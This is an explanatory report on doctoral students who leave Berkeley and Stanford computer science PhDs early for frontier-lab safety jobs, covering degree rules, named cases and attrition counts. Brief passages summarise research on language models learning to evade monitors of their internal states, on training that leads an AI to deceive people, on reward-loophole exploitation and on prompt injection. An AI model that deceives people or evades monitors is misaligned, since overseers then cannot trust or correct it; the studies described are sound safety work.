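# Doctoral students who leave Berkeley and Stanford for safety jobs at frontier AI labs before finishing the PhD

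## What does it mean to leave a PhD unfinished for a safety job?

Doctoral students in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley and at Stanford University usually spend five to six years on the degree, most of it on research under one professor. Some take a full-time job before finishing, in some cases on a safety team at a frontier lab. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, at present mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does), and safety evaluations and safeguards.

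An early leaver is a doctoral student who takes a full-time job before the university awards the degree. People tend to say that such a student "dropped out", which is not always true because some early leavers go back and finish. A non-completer is an early leaver who has withdrawn, or who has no degree and shows no public sign of working towards one. Judging whether an early leaver is a non-completer requires some knowledge of how a PhD works and what each university lets an absent student do.

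### The stages of the degree

At both universities a new student joins a department first and a research group later. In UC Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), a student who arrives without a research advisor gets a temporary one and has two semesters to find a permanent one (*EECS Graduate Handbook*, 2024). The permanent advisor supervises the research, decides when the dissertation is ready and is the first person the student should ask about funding. A student who doesn't find one cannot stay in the programme.

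Doctoral students at Berkeley must take at least 24 units of coursework with letter grades. They take an oral preliminary examination by the third semester. In computer science, two professors ask questions about one research area for 50 to 60 minutes. Students must also teach the equivalent of one semester at twenty hours a week and another at ten. The larger requirement is the qualifying examination, where the student presents a research area, and in most cases a thesis proposal, to a committee of four. EECS sets a deadline of six semesters, though its computer science students usually take the examination by the end of the fourth year. Across Berkeley, only 6 per cent of students since 1975 have failed at the first attempt. The student then pays $90 to advance to candidacy, writes the dissertation, gives a one-hour talk on it and files it. The department aims for students to complete the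 PhD in 11 semesters, or five and a half years.

Stanford's computer science PhD students spend the first year working with one to three professors in rotation. Under Stanford's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science*, they should have a permanent advisor by the end of that year, pass a qualifying examination by the end of the third, present a thesis proposal by the spring of the fourth, and then write and defend a dissertation. The degree takes five to six years on average, according to Stanford's *PhD* requirements page.

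Students who call themselves "PhD candidates" on their web pages may be a year or two less advanced at Stanford than at Berkeley. At Berkeley, students advance to candidacy after the qualifying examination, when little but the dissertation remains. Stanford expects its computer science students to reach candidacy by the end of the second year, before the qualifying examination is due. To do so, they need a permanent advisor, three foundation or breadth courses, and graduate courses with four different professors. Stanford's closer equivalent to Berkeley candidacy is Terminal Graduate Registration (TGR), which, under Stanford University's *Special Registration Statuses for Graduate Students*, is open to candidates who have finished everything except the oral examination and the dissertation.

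Doctoral students at Berkeley normally receive funding. The EECS department gives them a stipend or salary and covers tuition, fees and health insurance as long as they make good progress. After the first year, the money typically comes from a paid research job, except in the semesters when they do their required teaching. Stanford also pays its research and course assistants a salary with tuition benefits. So a student who leaves for an AI lab gives up a job, usually in their advisor's group, as well as a course of study.

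A student can also earn a master's degree on the way. EECS requires 24 units of coursework and a thesis or project report, and the graduate courses also count towards the doctorate, so someone who leaves after two or three years may have only the report left to write. A Stanford graduate student adds a degree programme by petition and, under the university's *5.4.1 Program Discontinuation and Reinstatement*, can use the same form to discontinue the old one. EECS expects students who want only the master's to finish in three semesters, so a master's from EECS after three or four years of study, with no doctorate following it, is a fair sign, but not proof, that the person left a PhD.

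### Leave, withdrawal and return

Stanford University's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students* allows a student to request up to a year of leave and then an extension of up to another year, with a limit of two years in total. The department can refuse. Under the university's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence*, students on leave keep their admitted status but are not registered and cannot fulfil any degree requirement, so they cannot defend a dissertation while on leave at a lab.

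Under Stanford University's *4.6.1 Doctoral Degrees, Candidacy*, candidacy lasts five calendar years, and an ordinary leave does not extend it. A student who reached candidacy at the end of the second year, left a year later and took the full two years of leave would return with two years of candidacy remaining. A student who lets the leave run out loses their place even without deciding to quit, because the registrar discontinues the programme of anyone who has neither enrolled nor obtained approval for a leave.

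A former student who wants to return after that, or after a voluntary withdrawal, must apply for reinstatement and pay a fee. The department decides whether to reinstate them, and may consider how long they have been away, what they did in that time, and whether it can support them academically and financially. If their candidacy has expired, the department must first agree to extend it.

Berkeley's EECS department describes no comparable leave. Students must register continuously until they complete the degree, and a student who has enrolled and then decides to miss a semester submits a withdrawal request. Under UC Berkeley's *Cancellation and Withdrawal*, that student cannot attend any later semester without readmission. Former graduate students who return to the same programme within five years can re-enrol without a fresh application, but EECS warns that readmission is not guaranteed.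 They need a plan for research and funding and, more importantly, a letter of academic, research and financial support from an EECS professor who will serve as their advisor. A Berkeley student who says they are "on leave" at a lab may well have formally withdrawn from the university.

Berkeley's *in absentia* registration doesn't help a student who takes a job in San Francisco, because it covers only degree research outside California. Doctoral students who qualify can use it for up to four semesters, paying 15 per cent of tuition and student services fees, plus health insurance.

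Finishing from a job is easier when the dissertation is nearly done. A Berkeley candidate with nothing left but filing can pay the Filing Fee, which is half the university registration fee, in place of normal fees for one semester. The student must have registered the semester before and can use the Filing Fee only once, so it doesn't cover several years at a lab with the dissertation unfinished. EECS bars students on the Filing Fee from university teaching and research posts but sets no such rule for outside jobs. A student who doesn't file by the end of that semester has to seek readmission or wait for the summer session.

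Stanford makes it easier to finish late. A student on TGR enrols for zero units at a reduced rate, which Stanford listed at $3,972 for 2024–25, and still counts as full-time. Students can also register once for a $150 Graduation Quarter in their last term. A former student who has only the defence or submission left can enter it directly on reinstatement. Visas narrow these options for international students at both universities, and Berkeley's EECS department warns that working more than half-time can jeopardise their status.

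### Five outcomes

These rules produce five situations that outsiders often confuse.

| Outcome | Standing at the university | Early leaver? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | No longer a student; return requires readmission (Berkeley) or reinstatement (Stanford) | Yes, and a non-completer |
| On leave | Stanford: keeps the place for up to two years. Berkeley EECS: no separate status | Yes; a non-completer if the leave lapses and the person does not return |
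| Working while still enrolled | Registers, owes fees and can complete requirements | Yes, if the job is full-time |
| Left and finished later | Received the degree after starting the job | Yes, but not a non-completer |
| Finished first, then hired | Received the degree before starting the job | No |

Withdrawal and leave are the hardest pair to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the person works full-time at a company and is not registered as a student. A person can also go from leave to withdrawal without announcing it, or without noticing.

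Dates can also mislead, because Stanford requires students to complete the oral examination at least a quarter before it confers the degree, and a Berkeley diploma arrives some months after filing. Somebody who defends in the winter and joins a lab in the spring can look like a dropout for a while. They are strictly an early leaver if the degree comes after the start date, even though no substantive work remains. Full-time work in the second or third year is difficult to combine with enrolment. EECS requires 12 units every semester (research units count), and it tells new students that most advisors will expect progress at a pace that discourages work in industry. "Working while still enrolled" therefore mostly describes people near the end of the PhD.

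### Schulman and Ziegler

Doctoral students were leaving early for AI labs before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. John Schulman came to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience, did his last laboratory rotation with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and moved to EECS because he was already spending all his time on that work. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing the PhD. In an interview during a later visit to the campus, Schulman told Manke that he had wanted to be somewhere people could talk about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in basically every area), a subject that he said "seemed crazy" at the time.

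Schulman finished his degree, but how he registered in his last months is unknown, so he could belong either with the students who worked while enrolled or with those who left and finished later. His case is good evidence that in 2015 a Berkeley student could start at a lab before graduating. It is weak evidence about safety teams, because he was a founder and the team he went on to lead worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

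*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, describes how Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine-learning PhD at Stanford and became a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He left the PhD first and then considered what to do next. He spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. Working from a list of 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, he read one or two a day and picked a handful to reproduce in code, sometimes working 12 hours a day until the programs ran properly. He also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. Wiblin and Harris estimated that the doctorate might have taken six years.

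By that account, Ziegler had left his PhD unfinished as of 2018. But he had no offer from OpenAI when he left Stanford. Neither man, then, was hired by a safety team directly out of the programme.

### What the job consists of

After about four months at OpenAI, Ziegler divided the problem of making a powerful AI system safe into two parts: giving the system the right objective, and making sure it pursues that objective robustly, including during training and when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. The safety team was then concentrating on the first part.

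In reinforcement learning, a system is trained to maximise a reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but for most things people want, nobody can write a formula that captures them, and a powerful system will exploit the loopholes in any formula that falls short. The OpenAI team had the system learn the reward from people instead. In one experiment, a person repeatedly compared two clips of a simulated hopping leg and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, the system controlling the leg had learned to do a backflip. By 2018 the team was trying to extend the method to systems that use natural language.

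That work spread beyond safety research. Schulman told Manke that he took up the same line of research around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and a version of it became one of the main innovations behind ChatGPT. So a student who joins a safety team may end up contributing to the company's products.

The team's projects were fairly small, with one or two researchers on each, while other groups at OpenAI put everyone on a single large effort, such as training an AI to play the video game Dota. The team's projects were therefore close in scale to a doctoral project, but this was only one team at one lab, eight years ago. Catherine Olsson, who had left a PhD in computational neuroscience with a master's degree and was then at Google Brain, warned in the same episode that "AI safety" is "definitely not one field". She contrasted MIRI's work on decision theory with experiments in deep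 reinforcement learning, and thought the two required enormously different skills. How much a student loses by leaving early presumably also depends on the kind of safety work.

It also depends on the job. A research scientist is mainly responsible for ideas, including which question to ask, what method might answer it, and what a result means. A research engineer builds the systems and runs the experiments that test those ideas. Ziegler described his own job in similar terms, as taking the team's researchers' ideas for training aligned systems, building prototypes, and experimenting to find out what mattered and how to make it work better. The line between the two roles is loose in practice, and Wiblin and Harris listed "the fluidity of roles in ML" among the episode's topics. A research scientist is also not necessarily a research lead, who chooses the questions and directs others, since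 a scientist can spend years on an agenda that somebody else set.

Stanford awards the PhD for high attainment in a field and the ability to do independent research. Berkeley's qualifying examination tests whether a student is likely to be able to "design and produce an acceptable dissertation". When OpenAI hired Ziegler as an engineer, it wanted to see that he could do the team's day-to-day work, and he prepared by getting other people's algorithms to run. For a job like his, the years of dissertation work that an early leaver skips would mostly have taught skills the employer did not ask for. A student who leaves for a scientist's post misses more relevant training, because much of what a dissertation teaches is how to choose and defend a research question.

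## Who has left since 2022, and what does the public record show?

Three Berkeley students who began a PhD in 2021 or 2022 were doing safety research at a frontier lab within three years, about half the time the degree usually takes. Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to *Erik Jenner*, a profile by MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Johannes Treutlein has been at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. Collin Burns went to OpenAI in 2023 or early 2024 and had left by late August 2024, when Fortune (2024) named him among the safety researchers who had recently resigned. Neither MATS profile mentions a completed doctorate, and Burns's own website lists no degree.

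Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins went to OpenAI after five or six years at Berkeley and may well have finished their PhDs. Their dates come from *Our People*, the list of staff, students and alumni of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre directed by Stuart Russell. For comparison, according to the same list, Scott Emmons received his PhD and works at Google DeepMind, while Lawrence Chan went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with his PhD still in progress. Niklas Lauffer, who is in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's 2026 graduating class, is also going to Google DeepMind (BAIR, 2026).

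"Unknown" in the table means the person's public biographies don't show whether the university awarded the degree. Some of these people may have a dissertation on file at Berkeley.

| Person | University and advisors | Started PhD | Joined | Employer and team | Degree status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Jenner | Berkeley; Stuart Russell | 2022 | February 2025 | Google DeepMind, AGI Safety & Alignment | Unknown; a former student according to MATS |
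| Johannes Treutlein | Berkeley; Stuart Russell | 2022 | 2024 | Anthropic, alignment stress-testing | Unknown; MATS mentions only the start |
| Collin Burns | Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein | About 2021 | 2023 or early 2024 | OpenAI, safety research | Unknown; no degree listed by Burns |
| Sam Toyer | Berkeley; Stuart Russell | 2018 | 2024 or January 2025 | OpenAI, model safety | Unknown; student until 2024 according to CHAI |
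| Olivia Watkins | Berkeley; Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell | 2019 | Date unknown | OpenAI, team unknown | Unknown; student until spring 2024 according to CHAI |
| *For comparison* | | | | | |
| Lawrence Chan | Berkeley; Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell | Date unknown | January 2023 | METR (non-profit) | In progress according to CHAI, in an old entry |
| Scott Emmons | Berkeley; Stuart Russell | Date unknown | Date unknown | Google DeepMind | Received, according to CHAI |
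| Niklas Lauffer | Berkeley; Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia | 2021 | After graduating in 2026 | Google DeepMind, agentic safety | In the class of 2026, according to BAIR |

There is no Stanford student in the table, for reasons that have as much to do with record-keeping as with where students go.

### How far the biographies can be trusted

The best evidence that someone finished a PhD is the dissertation. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now its chief futurist, links to his on his website, *Just Josh*, where he also gives its title, his advisors and the year he graduated from Berkeley (2021). The biographies of the first five people in the table contain no comparable details.

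CHAI's dates are weaker evidence, because someone may stop being a CHAI student in a different year from the one in which they receive the degree. For example, CHAI lists Thanard Kurutach as a student from 2016 to 2020 but adds that he graduated in 2021. CHAI states that some alumni graduated or hold a PhD, but it doesn't say so for Toyer and Watkins. This omission probably means nothing, because CHAI also doesn't mention a degree for Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who went on to be an assistant professor at MIT, a job that practically requires one.

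CHAI's entries also go out of date at different times. CHAI has added a student who began in autumn 2025, months after Jenner left for Google DeepMind, but it still lists Jenner as a current student, along with Treutlein, whom it describes as being in his first year. It lists Daniel Filan among the alumni as a research manager at MATS, but his biography still describes him as a PhD student. A listing as a current student is therefore good evidence only that the person was one when somebody last edited the entry.

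BAIR's list is more recent, from June 2026, but BAIR doesn't present it as a full register of graduates, so we can't infer from a missing name whether someone finished. A name on the list is decent but imperfect evidence that the student has finished or nearly finished the degree, since one entry gives "Have a great PhD journey :)" as what the student is looking for. Not everyone names an employer. One graduate who works on interpreting generative models gives only "Research scientist in industry" as the next step.

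In most cases the best clue is how long the person was at Berkeley. The EECS department aims for students to finish the PhD in five and a half years. A student who joins a lab after two or three years has almost certainly left before getting the degree, even if they finished it later, while one who joins after six has had time to finish. Jenner, Treutlein and Burns therefore count as early leavers here, while Toyer and Watkins remain doubtful. So far the first three also look like non-completers, since the only sign that any of them is still working towards a degree is CHAI's outdated student list.

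### Jenner

Jenner had worked on alignment before he started the PhD. He studied physics at Heidelberg and took a master's in artificial intelligence at Amsterdam, according to *Erik Jenner*, his entry in the class of 2022 listed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. He had also worked with CHAI on reward learning, the family of methods that includes OpenAI's backflip experiment. He studied how to interpret the reward models these methods produce and worked on the mathematical structure of reward functions. He arrived at Berkeley in 2022 as an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow, with Russell as his advisor.

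Jenner's research then shifted towards what happens inside trained models. In two forum posts from April 2024, he introduced mechanistic anomaly detection and set out research projects on it. The method records how a model processes trusted examples, then flags a new output if the model seems to have reached it by a different internal process, even if the output looks fine. In June 2024 he posted evidence that a neural network trained to play chess looks ahead at future moves. Emmons, then or recently a student in the same group, also worked on that result. According to MATS, Jenner also spent part of his time at CHAI stress-testing white-box monitors, which check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

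Jenner would have been in his sixth semester when he joined Google DeepMind in February 2025. The EECS deadline for the qualifying examination is the sixth semester, but many computer science students take it later. He may therefore have left before advancing to candidacy, in which case he had more than the dissertation left to do. His team is the main one at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

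The papers that followed are close to his earlier work. In June 2025, according to *Erik Jenner*, his entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, he and Rohan Gupta published a study of whether language models can learn to evade monitors that read their internal states. In July he published another on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Emmons was the first author of that paper, and Rohin Shah, an earlier CHAI student, was the last.

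A third paper from 2025, on using AI to write programs, has Russell as a co-author, but it is poor evidence that Jenner was still his student when it was published. It appeared at ICLR, a spring conference that takes submissions the previous autumn, and papers from a student's last year at a university often come out after the student has left.

### Treutlein

Treutlein had studied computer science and mathematics at Toronto, Oxford and the Technical University of Berlin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein*. Like Jenner, he started at Berkeley in 2022 under Russell, as an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow. He had already interned at CHAI. His stated interests were objective robustness and learned optimisation, which concern whether a model trained towards one goal may pursue another, especially in situations unlike its training.

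In the summer before his PhD, Treutlein took part in the first full-scale round of MATS, which had 31 scholars and seven mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the non-profit MIRI. This work led to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, with Hubinger as lead author, and a follow-up on forecasts that change the thing they predict. For example, a forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so rewarding a forecaster for accuracy no longer guarantees an honest answer. The follow-up appeared at a conference in 2023, around the end of Treutlein's first year of the PhD.

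In a testimonial on the MATS website, Treutlein says the programme acted as "a matchmaker between Evan Hubinger and me" and that he felt he had developed faster as a researcher since taking part. The source is hardly neutral, but it does show that he had found a mentor and a research topic, which students normally get from an advisor, outside the university before he began his PhD.

He has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024, looking for ways the company's alignment methods and safety tests could fail. MATS does not give the month he started, so he had been a doctoral student for somewhere between about 16 and 28 months when he moved. That is long enough to complete the coursework for a Berkeley master's, but it is not known whether he took one.

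### Burns

Burns is the best known of the three, and his dates are the hardest to establish. He and three co-authors released *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which appeared at ICLR in 2023. Shortly after the release, he was in the second year of his PhD, advised by Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein, so he would have started at Berkeley in about 2021.

Burns's next listed paper is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, presented at ICML in summer 2024. His co-authors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. ICML takes submissions in the winter, so Burns was presumably at OpenAI by early 2024 at the latest. He would then have spent between one and a half and three years at Berkeley. A more exact estimate would require a start date from Burns or OpenAI.

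Burns didn't stay at OpenAI for long. He left after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and before 26 August, when Fortune reported his departure. His LinkedIn profile, as reported by the trade news site MeriTalk, lists him at Anthropic from December 2024. He stayed there until 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly chose him to direct its centre for testing AI models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

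Burns had a few months between the two jobs, enough time to file a nearly finished dissertation but not to write one from scratch, and there is no sign that he went back to Berkeley. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions his education. The safest description is that he left the PhD early for a safety job at OpenAI and that nobody has published good evidence of a degree since.

Burns, like Jenner and Treutlein, had a research record before the PhD or from its beginning. He wrote two widely used tests of language models with Steinhardt and others, one on general knowledge and one on mathematics, which appeared at conferences in 2021. So none of the three used the early years of the doctorate to find out whether research suited him. Three people is a small sample, and early leavers without such a record would be harder to find because fewer of them would have public profiles.

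### Toyer, Watkins and other Berkeley students

Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. According to CHAI's page *Sam Toyer*, he was a PhD student from 2018 to 2024 and came to Berkeley from the Australian National University, where he had worked on automated planning and human pose estimation. At CHAI he was interested in agents that can infer their owners' preferences and act on them.

Toyer's later student work was on attacks against AI models. *Tensor Trust*, which dblp's *Sam Toyer* dates to ICLR 2024, studies prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text into a model's input to override its instructions. The attacks came from players of an online game. His co-authors included Watkins, who was second author, Abbeel, Darrell and Russell. By the end of January 2025, Toyer was publishing with OpenAI researchers on whether giving a model more computing time to reason makes it harder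 to attack. He must have joined OpenAI by then, probably in 2024.

Six years is one semester longer than the EECS target of eleven semesters. Watkins was a student for ten semesters, from autumn 2019 to spring 2024. Both had time to finish, and they probably either did so before starting work or filed a dissertation shortly afterward. If so, they should not count as dropouts. CHAI lists Watkins's job only as member of technical staff, a title OpenAI uses on many kinds of teams, so she may not have taken a safety job.

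Eric Wallace did a PhD at Berkeley with Klein and Dawn Song and now co-leads OpenAI's Alignment Training team, which works on capabilities as well as safety and alignment. Without the date of either the degree or the move, it is also unclear whether Wallace started the job before finishing the PhD.

Neither of Klein's two students in BAIR's class of 2026 is known to have taken a job at a frontier lab. Eve Fleisig is going to Princeton as a postdoctoral fellow, and Charlie Snell lists no next position. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote the two language-model tests with Burns, Song and Steinhardt, was a Berkeley student from 2018 to 2022. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

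### Students who finished first

Lauffer is the closest comparison to Jenner. Both had Russell as an advisor, they started a year apart, and both chose Google DeepMind. Lauffer stayed for nearly five years, working on multi-agent reinforcement learning and the risks that language-model agents pose when they interact. He told the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* that after finishing he would join Google DeepMind as a research scientist, to work on safety guarantees for agents that act in the real world. So a student could still get a safety job at that company in 2026 after completing the degree.

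Emmons also finished his PhD, though CHAI doesn't give the year. His doctoral work included an analysis of how training on human feedback can lead an AI to deceive people when it can see more than they can. By July 2025, he and Jenner, who apparently doesn't have a doctorate, were the first two people listed on a Google DeepMind paper. Both are research scientists there, so the company evidently doesn't reserve that title for people with doctorates.

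A doctorate does not always lead to a scientist's title. Lisa Dunlap, who researches the auditing of generative models, is in BAIR's class of 2026 and is going to Anthropic as a research engineer. The companies use these titles differently, and a research engineer at Anthropic may do work that Google DeepMind would give to a scientist. A job title is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether someone finished the PhD.

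Shah turned to safety later than Jenner and Treutlein, who had chosen the subject before they enrolled. He began at Berkeley in 2014 on program synthesis, which is getting computers to write programs automatically. According to CHAI, he moved to the centre only in the fourth year of his PhD, after he had come to see AI safety as an important problem. If he had left for industry after two and a half years, as Jenner did, he would have gone before he started on safety. He finished in 2020 and then went to DeepMind, where he works on technical safety.

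Chan doesn't fit neatly into either group. Since January 2023 he has evaluated large language models at METR, then called ARC Evals. Before that he was at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, where he worked on interpretability and on training models to withstand attacks. CHAI's entry describes him as "also pursuing a PhD" under Dragan and Russell. His move shows that students also leave for non-profits such as METR, not only for frontier labs.

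His status may have changed since that entry was written. Because EECS has no separate leave status, "also pursuing a PhD" could describe a student who is still registered or, loosely, one who has withdrawn and hopes to return. Those two students would be in very different positions if they wanted to finish.

### Stanford

Stanford has no case from this period as well documented as Jenner's, although Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Christopher Potts, Noah Goodman and Chelsea Finn all run groups there whose students have skills that a safety team could use. Yann Dubois was a doctoral student of Liang and Hashimoto and is now a researcher at OpenAI. Nothing indicates that the job is on a safety team, and it is unknown whether Dubois finished the degree, so the move doesn't belong in the table. The clearest Stanford example is still Daniel Ziegler, who had left his PhD by 2018.

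Berkeley leads the table partly because it has a research centre, CHAI, that specialises in alignment and publishes its students' names, so it doesn't follow that fewer Stanford students leave. Four of the five Berkeley students at the top of the table are on CHAI's list, which gives each student's starting year and, for those it counts as alumni, where they work now. Burns is not on the list, and his dates had to be pieced together from conference papers and news reports even though he is much better known than the other four. A Stanford student who left a language-model group without publicity would be even harder to trace.

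## How common is it, and has it grown?

Nobody has published the share of Berkeley or Stanford doctoral students who leave early for a safety team. At Berkeley, the documented cases make up between 1 and 2 per cent of recent AI-related PhD students, and the true share could be much higher. There is no estimate for Stanford. More cases have come to light since 2022 than before, but there are so few that growth in the labs' safety teams could account for the difference.

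### The missing fraction

The proper measure would be the fraction of students who started a PhD in the relevant research groups in a given year and joined a frontier lab's safety team full-time before getting the degree. Entry year matters because students who started in 2025 have barely had time to leave, and because the people who leave in any one year come from several intakes of different sizes.

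The share of students who leave also depends heavily on which group they are compared with. Burns, Jenner and Treutlein all started at Berkeley in 2022 or about a year earlier. Jenner and Treutlein are two of only four PhD students with a 2022 start on CHAI's list, so half of that group left early for a safety team. Berkeley as a whole awarded 103 PhDs in AI-software-related fields in 2024, and Stanford awarded 95, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. If Berkeley took in about that many students in each of 2021 and 2022, the three early leavers made up about 1.5 per cent of them. The count of three is a minimum, since it includes only people whose departure left a public trace. The percentage is also rough, because an intake is usually larger than a graduating class and universities classify their degrees differently.

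The national data on doctorates are very good, but they cover only people who finish. The Survey of Earned Doctorates is an annual census of new PhDs. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) built something close to a second census in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, using dissertations to identify about 226,000 science and engineering graduates of US universities from 2019 to May 2026 and LinkedIn profiles to find out where they went to work. Someone who joined a lab in 2024 and filed a dissertation in 2026 would be included but would look like any other graduate, unless a researcher compared the filing date with the job's start date.

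Universities have records of who stopped registering, and the labs have records of whom they hired without a PhD, but nobody has publicly combined the two. That leaves the web pages where departments and research centres list their students.

### Counting one centre

CHAI's list is the best place to try a count. In September 2026 it listed 15 former PhD students among its alumni, 20 current PhD students, and Emmons among its affiliates, for a total of 36 people. The table sorts them by the five outcomes as far as the evidence allows.

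| Outcome | People | Of whom at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Finished first, then hired | 8: Fisac, Gates, Gilbert, Hadfield-Menell, Lauffer, Milli, Sadigh, Shah | Lauffer, Shah |
| Finished, but possibly after starting the job | 2: Emmons, Kurutach | Emmons |
| Withdrew, or working while still enrolled | 3: Chan, Jenner, Treutlein | Jenner, Treutlein |
| On leave | None (Berkeley EECS has no such status) | None |
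| No longer a student at CHAI, degree not stated | 6: Dennis, Filan, Gleave, Hendrycks, Toyer, Watkins | Dennis, Toyer, Watkins |
| Listed as a current student, not verified | 17 | Unknown |

Five of the 15 alumni entries state that the person received the degree. Three more almost certainly did: Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fisac, who is now an assistant professor at Princeton. Of the six others whose degree is unstated, Adam Gleave, Hendrycks and Filan work at safety organisations outside the frontier labs. Michael Dennis was a student from 2016 to 2023 and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, though CHAI doesn't say which team he is on.

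At least two of the 36 students (6 per cent) left early for a frontier lab's safety team. The number could be as high as 23 (64 per cent) if Dennis, Toyer, Watkins and Emmons all started on a safety team before receiving their degrees and all 17 unverified students also left early for safety teams. Without those 17, the range is two to six out of 19 (11 to 32 per cent). The true figure for the 19 is probably near the bottom of that range, because Dennis, Toyer and Watkins each spent five to seven years at Berkeley, long enough to finish a PhD.

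The 17 may not all still be at Berkeley. CHAI's entry for Jenner was 19 months out of date. Seven of the 17 started in 2019 or 2020 and would have been entering their seventh or eighth year, well past the department's target. Some of them have probably graduated, and others may have left without finishing, but CHAI's list doesn't show which ones.

When the same alumni are sorted by entry year, early departures for safety teams seem to rise sharply, but the list may undercount them among older students. Of the twelve alumni who started between 2012 and 2018, at most two (Dennis and Toyer) could have left early for a safety team, compared with at least two of the four who started in 2022. However, some of the older group were already several years into their PhDs when they joined the centre. Shah joined in his fourth year, so the list could not have included him if he had left in his third.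 A student who dropped out in 2017 might also have been removed from the page.

Even a perfect count of CHAI students would be little evidence of how common this is across Berkeley and Stanford. CHAI students chose a centre devoted to alignment, so they probably leave for safety jobs more often than other AI students. But the count would also omit students in Berkeley's language-model groups, such as Burns. A few people on the list took PhDs outside computer science, including Vael Gates in neuroscience and Thomas Krendl Gilbert in machine ethics and epistemology. No one on the list was a doctoral student at Stanford.

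### Attrition and first jobs

Without a direct count, one might start with the overall dropout rate in computer science. The main source on doctoral students in the field is the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American computing departments. *Doctoral Programs*, the PhD section of the 2025 survey, reports how many students applied, enrolled, passed their qualifying exams and graduated. These are separate totals for each year, and they don't show how many students from a given entering class finished or left.

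The totals do suggest an indirect method. Take one year's enrolment, add the new students and subtract the graduates, and anyone missing the following year should be someone who left. Sixty-three departments and schools reported in every year from 2020 to 2025. They had 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2024–25, which was 5 per cent more than the year before, so the earlier figure was about 9,577. About 1,701 new students arrived in between and about 1,164 graduated. This gives

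9,577 + 1,701 − 1,164 − 10,056 = 58 leavers,

or 0.6 per cent of the students. But some of the published percentages are rounded, and the rounding alone could move the answer to anywhere between 3 and 114. Students who return after a break, or who move up from a master's programme, may also add to enrolment without counting as new, and each of them would hide one person who left. The method is too fragile to give a usable rate.

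Even a reliable attrition rate would combine students who left for AI safety jobs with those who failed an examination, fell out with an advisor, became ill or took a job in finance. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, ran a seven-year project on PhD completion and attrition. One of the project's four publications reports on exit surveys, but those surveys went to people who had completed the degree.

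The most commonly quoted figures are about first jobs after graduation. In the Fortune article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, Sternlicht (2025) reported that 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with 20 per cent two decades earlier, and that some professors feared a "brain drain". But according to Stanford HAI, industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent by 2024.

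| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Went to academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Total, including government | 362 | 388 | 442 |

The number of graduates going to industry hardly changed, but industry's share fell because there were more graduates and almost all of the additional ones stayed in academia. In computing as a whole, industry's share was nearly flat, at 60.4 per cent in 2020 and 61.4 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association.

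Early leaving probably explains a small part of the fall at most. If the students keenest on industry left before finishing their degrees, they would be missing from the graduate statistics, and the share of graduates going to industry would fall. But to bring the 2024 share back up to 77 per cent, about 240 more people would need to have gone to industry without graduating, nearly as many as the 288 who graduated and went, and early leaving on that scale would be easy to notice.

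Students do leave early for industry jobs outside safety research. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht about a star student with no professional experience who had recently dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The statistics on graduates exclude that student, and an attrition rate would count the departure but not the reason for it.

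### The NBER study

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides the most detailed evidence on people leaving universities for AI companies. It links authors in a large database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of each person's employer and quarterly earnings. The linked records cover about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, even after they stopped publishing.

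Industry employed 48 per cent of AI researchers in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. In these figures, industry means any employer other than a university or college, and people with more than one job are classified by the best-paid one. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, and count as AI researchers if they have published more in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or data science, than in any other.

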